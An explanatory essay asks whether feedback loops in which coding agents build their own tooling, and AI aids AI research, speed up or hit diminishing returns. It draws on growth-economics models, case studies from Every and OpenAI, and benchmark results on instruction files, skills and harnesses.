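# Do AI-assisted tooling feedback loops accelerate or run into diminishing returns?

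## What makes a feedback loop sustain itself

A feedback loop is a process whose output improves the means of producing more output. Software developers now run such loops with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model working through a program, called the harness, that lets it read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Agent tooling includes the harness as well as written instructions, reusable skills, scripts, tests and stored memory. Agents can write much of this tooling themselves, and good tooling makes their next task easier, even when that task is writing more tooling. AI companies run a larger loop, in which AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. People in both settings often say that the gains compound. Some expect the loops to keep speeding up with no extra people, chips or money from outside, while others expect a large benefit that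 levels off. The answer depends on how strong the feedback is, and economists who study innovation have a fairly simple way to state how strong it must be for a loop to keep speeding up.

A developer has been checking an agent's changes to a billing program by hand. The developer then asks the agent to write a test suite, a few hundred small checks that run in a minute and show whether the program still calculates invoices correctly. The agent can now run the checks and fix its own mistakes before the developer looks at anything, so the next task takes less of the developer's time. This is already a feedback loop as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. They add that most technologies arguably have this kind of feedback, so we can conclude very little from its presence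 alone.

If the suite cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 45, the developer completes a third more tasks per day from then on. The saved hours accumulate every month, but the gain is one-off because the rate of work rises once and then stays the same.

Now suppose that the developer keeps using the saved time to build more tools, and that each tool raises speed by a further third. If useful tools get harder to think of at the same rate as the developer gets faster, each round still takes four weeks. Speed rises to 1.33 times the original, then 1.78, then 2.37, and reaches almost 18 times after ten rounds. This is steady exponential growth, as in a savings account, and it is what "compounding" literally means. If useful tools stayed as easy to find as they were at the start, growth would speed up, because the rounds would shorten from four weeks to three, then to a little over two. If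 tools got harder to find faster than the developer sped up, gains would keep coming but at longer and longer intervals. Talk of compounding tends to obscure this last case.

After two or three rounds, a developer could hardly tell these paths apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so speed alone is poor evidence of how strong a loop is.

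### The law of idea production

The mathematician I. J. Good made the optimistic case in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) reproduces in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Each machine may well design a better one, but "unquestionably" is unjustified because Good didn't say how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

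*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that improvements get harder to make. Across the industries, products and firms it examines, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

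A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 has room for both ideas, and several recent studies of automated AI research start from it. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software it usually stands for efficiency, the amount of useful work done per unit of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A improves. R is research input, the amount of research being done at a given moment by people or machines. The constant δ (delta) converts research into progress.

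The exponent λ (lambda) stands for duplicated effort, which economists also call "stepping on toes". At its maximum, λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because many researchers try the same things or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, which varies as R^λ · A^(−β). With β = 1 and a research team of constant size, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

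For any β above 0, a constant research team produces slowing growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) recounts Jones's explanation that technology rose exponentially for so long because the number of researchers was also growing exponentially. Moore's Law fits this account. Chip density doubled on schedule for decades because companies kept hiring, and the feedback from better chips to chip design was never strong enough to sustain that pace by itself. Growth can therefore be smoothly exponential even in a loop that would slow down as soon as the outside supply of researchers stopped growing.

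### The threshold

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* closes the loop in the simplest possible way. Imagine that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so R is proportional to A. Writing R = cA and putting it into the law gives:

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

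The proportional growth rate now varies as A^(λ−β). Technology enters twice, once as a help (more research gets done) and once as a hindrance (the remaining ideas are harder), and everything turns on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β exceeds λ, growth slows. Economists express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times that A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives an equivalent definition in terms of growth rates: if inputs grow exponentially at g per cent, outputs grow at r times g per cent. The threshold is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at exactly the same point, but the two numbers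 are otherwise different.)

The arithmetic is simplest when no effort is duplicated (λ = 1). Each doubling of A then needs 2^β times as much research as the previous one, but each doubling also doubles the research done per month. At r = 0.8, β is 1.25, so each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 2.38/2, or about 1.19, times as long. At r = 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.89 times as long.

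| r (with λ = 1) | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time taken, relative to the previous doubling | Eleventh doubling, relative to the first | First ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 5.7 | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 6.3 years |

Small differences in r around 1 matter a good deal over ten doublings but barely show over two or three. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Duplicated effort weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. With λ = 0.5 and r still at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.09 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes 2.4 times as long as the first.

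The writer Ajeya Cotra calls the two sides of the threshold "foom" and "fizzle". "Fizzle" slightly understates the growth at r = 0.8, where A grows as the fourth power of time. Its percentage growth rate falls, but A has no ceiling. A loop that fails to sustain its own acceleration can still be very valuable to the people who run it. With the same β and a research force of constant size, the eleventh doubling would take about 5,800 times as long as the first without the feedback, compared with 5.7 times as long with it.

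In at least one historical case, human population growth, each doubling took less time than the one before. Forethought uses this example, reasoning that more people grow more food and also think of better ways to grow it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion around 2000. It has not doubled again, and its growth has slowed.

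At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take a finite amount of time, a little over nine years if the first takes one year. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen, and physical limits would stop the doublings long before then. People who use such models claim only that the curve might fit reality for a while, perhaps across a very wide range of capability, until some limit not included in the equation stops it from fitting.

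One such limit is the time each trip round the loop takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems that work on doubling computer speed and then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that this result depends on the intervals shrinking towards zero. If each trip has some minimum duration, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each trip adds, though it could still grow faster than any exponential. In AI research, each trip includes training the next model, which will always take some time.

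### Weak links, ceilings and the choice of scale

The assumption that R is proportional to A is strong, and it never holds exactly while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues treat a loop as a chain of links and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in the quantity before it. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If a one per cent rise in A raises research input by only s per cent, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in Jones's law becomes r × s > 1. For example, if s is one half, r must exceed 2.

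For the developer with the billing program, s is probably small. The developer spends most of the time saved by the test suite on the billing program, which is what the employer pays for, and only a little on more tooling. The suite also doesn't change the model that does the work.

A loop's strength can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which a loop passes the threshold for a time and then falls back below it. A spurt can end because AI improves only part of a job. Suppose a job has two steps with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper makes the whole job 1.8 times cheaper, and even making it free would make the job only 2 times cheaper. A spurt can also end because the thing being improved has a natural ceiling. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, further research can at most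 double that. Test suites have a similar ceiling, because once the checks catch nearly every error, adding more will catch few new ones.

The standard law treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection seems fair, and it applies equally to large numbers of mediocre AI agents.

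It is also unclear what A should measure. Most of these models use efficiency because it has natural units, and Ord notes that they describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. With broader measures of ability, the apparent rate of progress depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, a rating based on game results. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years. Any claim that AI progress is speeding up should therefore specify the scale.

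### Competing meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public argument about these loops uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised it in the 2000s. He meant an AI that takes on the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", a phrase quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. People now use the term much more broadly. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sort current usage by how much the speaker requires for something to count as RSI.

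Some people apply the term RSI to any feedback from AI to AI development. METR's researchers attribute this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong. Ord deliberately uses the term this broadly too, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. The developer Willison (2026) also uses it broadly, defining it as "when AI systems help train their successors".

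Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses a much stricter definition. The loop must be closed, each generation must bring larger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert thinks AI systems are already improving themselves but will not meet these conditions, because friction grows with the number of agents and the complexity of the models. Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

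Others use autonomy as the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says this has not happened yet. According to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a looser, "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speed-up in productivity.

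Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. A fully automated research programme with r = 0.8 would slow down, decade after decade. A company whose staff still choose every experiment could accelerate for some years if AI made the rest of the work fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop RSI as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs.

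The distinction matters for Anthropic's own argument. Favaro and Clark write that even if Claude, the company's AI model, never learns to choose good research directions, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher can steer far more work. But if choosing directions makes up 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, output per researcher rises at most twentyfold. That would transform a company, but it is a one-off gain, however long it takes to arrive. Output could rise further only if AI also took over some of the choosing, which Favaro and Clark regard as a real possibility.

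Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, drawing on a survey of the field by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Chen and colleagues hold that every improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. In the billing program, that signal is the test suite. The agent can correct any error the tests catch without the developer's help, but a person still has to notice errors in invoice rules that no test covers.

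## How developers use agents to improve their own agent tooling

When an agent makes an error that no test covers, the developer can either just correct it or also change the tooling so that the agent is less likely to repeat it. Changing the tooling completes one turn of the feedback loop.

Suppose the agent working on the billing program rounds sales tax on every line of an invoice instead of once on the total, so some invoices come out a cent too high. After a customer complains, the developer traces the error to an unwritten rule that all the company's accountants know, and has the agent fix the code. If the developer stops there, the next session may well repeat the mistake, because the agent knows only what its model learned in training and what it reads during that session. The developer therefore also stores the lesson where later sessions will load or run it. Several places would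 work, and each affects the agent's next attempt differently.

| Tooling | In the billing program | Effect on the agent's next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The line "round tax once, on the total" | The agent has the rule before it writes any code, but may overlook it |
| Reusable skill | Step-by-step directions for changing a tax rule | The agent loads the directions only for tax work and follows a known procedure |
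| Test | A sample invoice with a known correct total | The agent may still make the mistake, but it sees the wrong total and can correct it before a person looks |
| Linter rule (an automatic check on how code is written) | A ban on rounding outside the tax module | The agent gets an error wherever it breaks the rule, even in code that no test runs |
| Script | A command that prints a finished invoice | The agent can see or do something that it previously needed a person for |

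Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, divides agent tooling into guides and sensors in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). Guides, such as instructions and skills, direct the agent before it writes anything, while sensors, such as tests and linters, check what it has written. Without sensors, a developer never finds out whether the guides worked, and without guides, the agent keeps making and repairing the same mistakes. Böckeler adds that neither conventional automatic checks nor reviews by a language model reliably catch some of the more serious failures, such as a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood request.

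Scripts can remove a person from a step. Atomic Object's *Engineering Sustainable Speed*, a software consultancy's guide, describes an agent that has to click through a web page to find out whether an invitation email went out. The team builds a tool that reads the test mailbox directly and can reuse it for every later email feature. The guide's rule of thumb is to store a correction once someone has made it twice.

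Lessons that can become automatic checks are probably worth the most. Brooker argues in *What's Easy Now?* that access to accurate feedback will limit what coding agents can do. Agents already do well at making programs faster, where a benchmark can clearly measure the result, and less well at software architecture, where engineers tend to know good work only when they see it. A developer can write down an architectural preference, but the agent can't reliably check its work against it.

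Instruction files in public code repositories do seem to grow as this loop would lead us to expect. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed between 59 and 67 per cent of them in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Research summarised in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that the changes are mostly small, frequent additions. That fits a habit of adding a line after each mistake, but it doesn't show whether the lines help, and controlled tests of the files have produced conflicting results.

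### Compound engineering

The media and software company Every has made storing lessons a fixed step in its process. Its guide, *Compound Engineering*, sets out four steps. In the plan step, agents research the existing code and draft a detailed plan. In the work step, an agent carries out the plan and runs the tests. In the review step, up to 14 specialised agents look for security holes, slow database queries and other faults. In the compound step, six more agents write up the problem and its solution in a searchable file, and general rules go into CLAUDE.md. The developer then asks whether the system would catch the same problem next time.

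Every's *My AI Had Already Fixed the Code Before I Saw It* (2025) describes one turn of this loop. Kieran Klaassen, who runs the company's email assistant Cora, wanted Cora to detect when users were getting annoyed. He gave the agent a sample conversation and had it write a test, then the detector. The detector caught the frustration in only four of ten runs. The agent read the logs of the six failures, found that the detector was missing polite phrases such as "Hmm, not quite", and revised its prompt. The detector then succeeded in nine of ten runs. Klaassen saved the procedure in CLAUDE.md for building similar detectors. The improvement from four to nine is a small measurement, made on the same conversation the agent had used for tuning. The saved procedure is the benefit that might compound, and its value depends on how often Klaassen builds similar detectors.

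Every's central claim is that each piece of work makes the next one easier. In *Compound Engineering*, Klaassen and Shipper concede that the code still grows more complex with every feature, but argue that the agents' stored knowledge also grows and more than makes up for it. They don't measure how fast either one grows. They say the result is that one developer can do the work of five, "based on our experience". The guide claims, also without data, that an hour spent creating a review agent saves ten hours of review over the next year, and that teaching the system "pays exponential dividends".

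Outsiders can see that Every runs five products, each built mainly by one person, and that thousands of people use them. This shows that a small team can do a lot with agents, but not how much storing lessons helped. The same models would have helped Every even if it had stored none, and there is no comparison team that worked without stored lessons. The organisers' notes on Klaassen (2026), in *The Era of Compound Engineering*, make the same point about the claim that one engineer with a system for storing lessons can outperform whole teams without one.

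The method also takes time away from building features. Every advises developers to spend half their engineering time on improving the system, compared with the 10 per cent it says traditional teams spend. A developer who cuts feature work from 90 per cent of the week to 50 per cent must build features 1.8 times as fast to deliver as many as before.

Will Larson, the chief technology officer of the credit-card company Imprint, set up Every's compound engineering commands there in about an hour. In *Learning from Every's Compound Engineering*, Larson calls planning and agentic coding well-known practices and thinks that most practitioners already have some form of agent review. The compound step largely automated something Larson had often done only after noticing a problem and deciding to act on it, which was to ask an agent to update its instructions. Larson recommends the method as an experiment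 that takes little effort, but doesn't report any effect on the company's output. Larson also expected the makers of Claude Code and Cursor, two widely used coding agents, to add many of the practices to their products within months, which would give the same benefit to developers who had never heard of compound engineering.

In *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, Larson writes that Imprint went from about 6 software releases a week to between 200 and 400 within a year, while its engineering staff doubled. Larson credits a complete overhaul of the release system, which two infrastructure engineers mostly carried out over two months, and does not credit the stored lessons. Release counts also don't measure how much each release contained.

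### Harness engineering

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, describes a similar habit, which he calls "harness engineering", in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026). "Harness" here covers all agent tooling, not only the program that runs the model. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, Hashimoto builds something to stop it from happening again. For simple errors, such as running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md. For others, he writes a small program, such as one that takes screenshots. Every line in Ghostty's AGENTS.md was prompted by some bad agent behaviour, and Hashimoto writes that the file "almost completely resolved them all". This is an expert's impression, and he gives no count of errors before and after.

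Six days later OpenAI published a much longer account, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes a team that spent five months building an internal product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under the rule that people would write no code. The team started from an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex wrote the product, the tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instruction file. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what capability was missing and had Codex build it.

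Lopopolo gives an example in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. An alert went off because some code waited for a network reply with no time limit. Lopopolo asked Codex to add a limit and to amend the team's reliability documentation to require one for all network calls. Agents read the rule in later sessions, and the team can derive tests from it or give it to an agent that reviews code. The interviewer objected that a permanent rule may need exceptions nobody thought of. Lopopolo replied that the team's prompts allow agents to push back.

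The team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, which made things worse because it crowded out the task and soon filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and set up an agent that regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. When written guidance fell short, they enforced the rule with custom linters, whose error messages include repair instructions so that the agent gets the guidance when it needs it. The engineers also gave Codex access to the running product, its logs and its performance data, so that it could work on a request such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds" without a person timing each attempt.

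The team also needed tooling to fix problems that the agents created. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the code, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their standards into the repository and set background agents to find violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Removing the Friday work entirely would give the team a quarter more time for everything else, but they can make that gain only once.

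The article reports that after five months the repository held about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). Lopopolo says the team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and that this rate rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven. The most quoted figure is the team's own estimate that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. In the interview, Lopopolo recalls that the first month and a half went ten times slower than working by hand. If both figures are right, the remaining three and a half months must have gone about 14 times faster than by hand.

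Better tooling could explain why the work started slowly and then sped up, but so could better models, since the team went through several model versions during the project. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), notes on a later talk with Lopopolo, reports a rise from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5. The starting figure is probably a slip for 3.5 per day, because 1,500 pull requests in five months from three to seven engineers is 10 to 23 per engineer per week. The rise would therefore be closer to three- to sevenfold than twentyfold. Better models and better tooling both contributed, in unknown shares.

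In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points out that the measures in OpenAI's article protect the internal quality of the code, but found no explanation in it of how the team checked that the product does what it should. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know whether the design of such a program will stay coherent over years, and warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

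### When another improvement stops paying for itself

None of these accounts lists the tooling improvements in the order the team made them, with the time each one took and saved. A made-up example shows why that matters. A developer's first improvement takes 5 hours and saves 10 hours a month. Each later one also takes 5 hours, but saves only 70 per cent as much as the one before.

Successive improvements save 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4, 1.7 and so on hours a month. The total stays below 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 hours a month, however many improvements the developer makes. Savings are likely to diminish in practice because a sensible developer deals with the most frequent mistakes first.

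Improvements can also become less effective when the model or the code changes. When a new version of Codex became less likely to wait for slow commands, Lopopolo's team had to rework its build system, the software that assembles the finished program, until it ran in under a minute. In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) suggests from experience that fast-changing repositories can become difficult for agents after three to six months.

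If each improvement in the example stays useful for three months, the first saves 30 hours in total and the sixth saves 5.04, just enough to make up for the time spent making it. The seventh would save only 3.5 hours, less than it takes to make. The developer should therefore stop at six, which together save about 29 hours a month. Even if improvements lasted a year, only the first nine would save more time than they took.

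Agents make tooling much faster to build, but this too increases the time it saves by less than it seems. If each improvement took one hour to build instead of five, ten of them would be worth making over a three-month life, but the monthly saving would rise only from 29 hours to 32. The developer would reach the same ceiling sooner and with less work.

For the loop to accelerate, the tooling would also have to make the search for new tooling more productive, so that five hours of searching turned up larger improvements than it otherwise would. Let each improvement multiply the productivity of the next search by some factor. The next improvement then saves 0.7 times that factor as much as the last. (Savings count work at the original pace, so they can exceed the hours in a working month.)

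| Search productivity multiplied by | Next saving, relative to the last | Monthly saving after ten improvements, if none wears out | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 32 hours | 33 hours |
| 1.20 | 0.84 | 52 hours | 63 hours |
| 1.43 | 1.00 | 100 hours | none |
| 1.50 | 1.05 | 126 hours | none |

At a factor of 1.2, each improvement makes the developer 20 per cent better at finding the next. Despite this feedback, total savings still level off. Spending the saved hours on more tooling would make the savings reach their limit sooner but would not raise it. Each improvement saves more than the one before only if the factor is above about 1.43.

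Some of OpenAI's tooling does help with the search. Its background agents look for recurring faults and propose repairs, and according to Tessl they also use engineers' verdicts on earlier proposals to refine their criteria for good code. Every's compound step also finds lessons that Larson previously had to notice without help. Both probably raise the factor above 1, but it is unknown whether they bring it close to 1.43. A team could find out by logging the hours each improvement took and the hours it saved.

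## How much tooling adds to a model, and how long the gain lasts

Without such a log, the best evidence comes from experiments that test the same model on the same tasks with and without a piece of tooling, such as an instruction file, a skill or a whole harness. The measured effects range from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 70, and the large gains appear mostly where the tooling supplies something the model would otherwise lack.

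### Instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction files for coding agents on 438 tasks, all bug fixes or new features from public Python repositories. For 300 of the tasks, the repositories had no instruction file, so the agents wrote one. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had already written one. Four pairings of an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, with a model attempted the tasks with and without the files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed the task's tests.

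| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 300, popular repositories | −0.5% | +20% |
| Agent | 138, lesser-known repositories | −2% | +23% |
| Developers | the same 138 | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant. Developers' files did significantly better than agents' files on the same tasks, and stronger models didn't reliably write better files than weaker ones.

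The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Most agent-written files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

The experiment probably understates the value of a file like the one for the billing program. Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent rewrite the 138 task descriptions as precise specifications and write new tests to match, so an unwritten rule like the one on rounding tax had little chance to matter. They recommend instruction files for such unusual conventions, but advise against agent-written files for now. Instruction files may not always raise costs, either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions a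 test in which they saved Codex agents time and computation, although that test didn't control for how the files reached the agent.

### Skills

Skills written or chosen by people help more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without skills to 50.5 per cent with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. With skills, Kimi K2.6 passed 54.0 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than the stronger GPT-5.5 passed without them in the same harness.

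The gain was 11.6 points in software engineering, compared with 28.8 in natural science, perhaps because models learn more about programming procedures in training. The average overstates what a typical skill would add, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skills and then solve the tasks with only those. The agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing skills and had too little left for the task, and some followed advice that was stated confidently but wrong. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier run of the benchmark in which the loss was only 1.3 points.

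This result counts against a loop in which agents write their own tooling, but it doesn't directly test the loops at Every or OpenAI. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no mistakes to learn from. Klaassen and Lopopolo had agents record a lesson after something went wrong, when the agents could find out from a test or a person whether the repair worked.

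Skills can also become less useful as a library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told agents to load the right skills, then let agents decide whether to load them, and later mixed in irrelevant skills or had agents search a collection of 34,000. Pass rates dropped substantially as the conditions became more realistic, even while the right skills were still available. A developer who stores a lesson after every task may therefore find that each new lesson makes the older ones harder to find.

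### Harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 per cent in one harness and 57.8 per cent in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for).

A gap of 5.7 points could be chance. Ten runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points, according to research cited by Liu and Han (2026) in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same setup, using seven models on bug-fixing tasks. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of long conversations.

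On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. On a set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

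The choice of harness did matter for some models. OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind with one model, apparently because it doesn't resume when a response reaches the length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

A harness can matter much more when the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. The test harness shortened old tool results as the context filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With this harness, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 when it received the full conversation.

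### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules, so an agent must work out the aim and the controls by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of the model, whose best run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run on the standard setup.

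OpenAI had tested the same two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. With both problems fixed, Sol scored almost three times as high on the public games while writing a sixth as many tokens.

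| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 | Faisal |

The largest reported effect comes from a company that makes a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the company's harness, compared with 30.16 per cent officially.

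OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and didn't build them for these games, so the result is good evidence that poor tooling can hide much of a model's ability in long tasks that depend on memory. But it doesn't show that a developer could gain another 30 points by building more tooling, because anyone who uses Codex already has both settings.

A developer would learn even less from tooling built for a particular benchmark. In a third setup, which let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one maze-like game and then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols. A program like that is probably useful only in that game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize left provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without those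 settings.

### Why tooling loses value

If the company with the billing program moves its tax calculation into a separate service, the instruction file will still direct agents to round tax in the old module, so an agent may edit code that no longer affects any invoice. The sample invoice with a known total is more durable because it stays valid wherever the calculation happens. If the tax rules change, the test fails and someone has to look at it. An outdated instruction doesn't cause a failure that would alert anyone, which helps to explain how Lopopolo's team ended up with a file full of old rules.

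Instructions also give a model more to process. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agent-written files led GPT-5.2 to use 14 to 22 per cent more reasoning tokens. They suspect that the extra instructions made the tasks harder. Li and colleagues found that bundles of up to three skill modules worked better than larger ones. Length alone may not be the problem, though, because the instruction files averaged only 641 words and longer ones did no worse than shorter ones.

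A new model may also no longer need a workaround that helped an old one. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and the number of hard tasks it solved changed by at most one out of 45. Removing the file-editing tools made as little difference. With the newer Opus 5.5, the simple mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 tasks, and Claude Code solved 36 or 37 in each of three runs. Old guidance can even do harm. In the worst case in *SoK*, skills lowered the pass rate by 39.3 points on a task the model already did well, because they contained conflicting advice.

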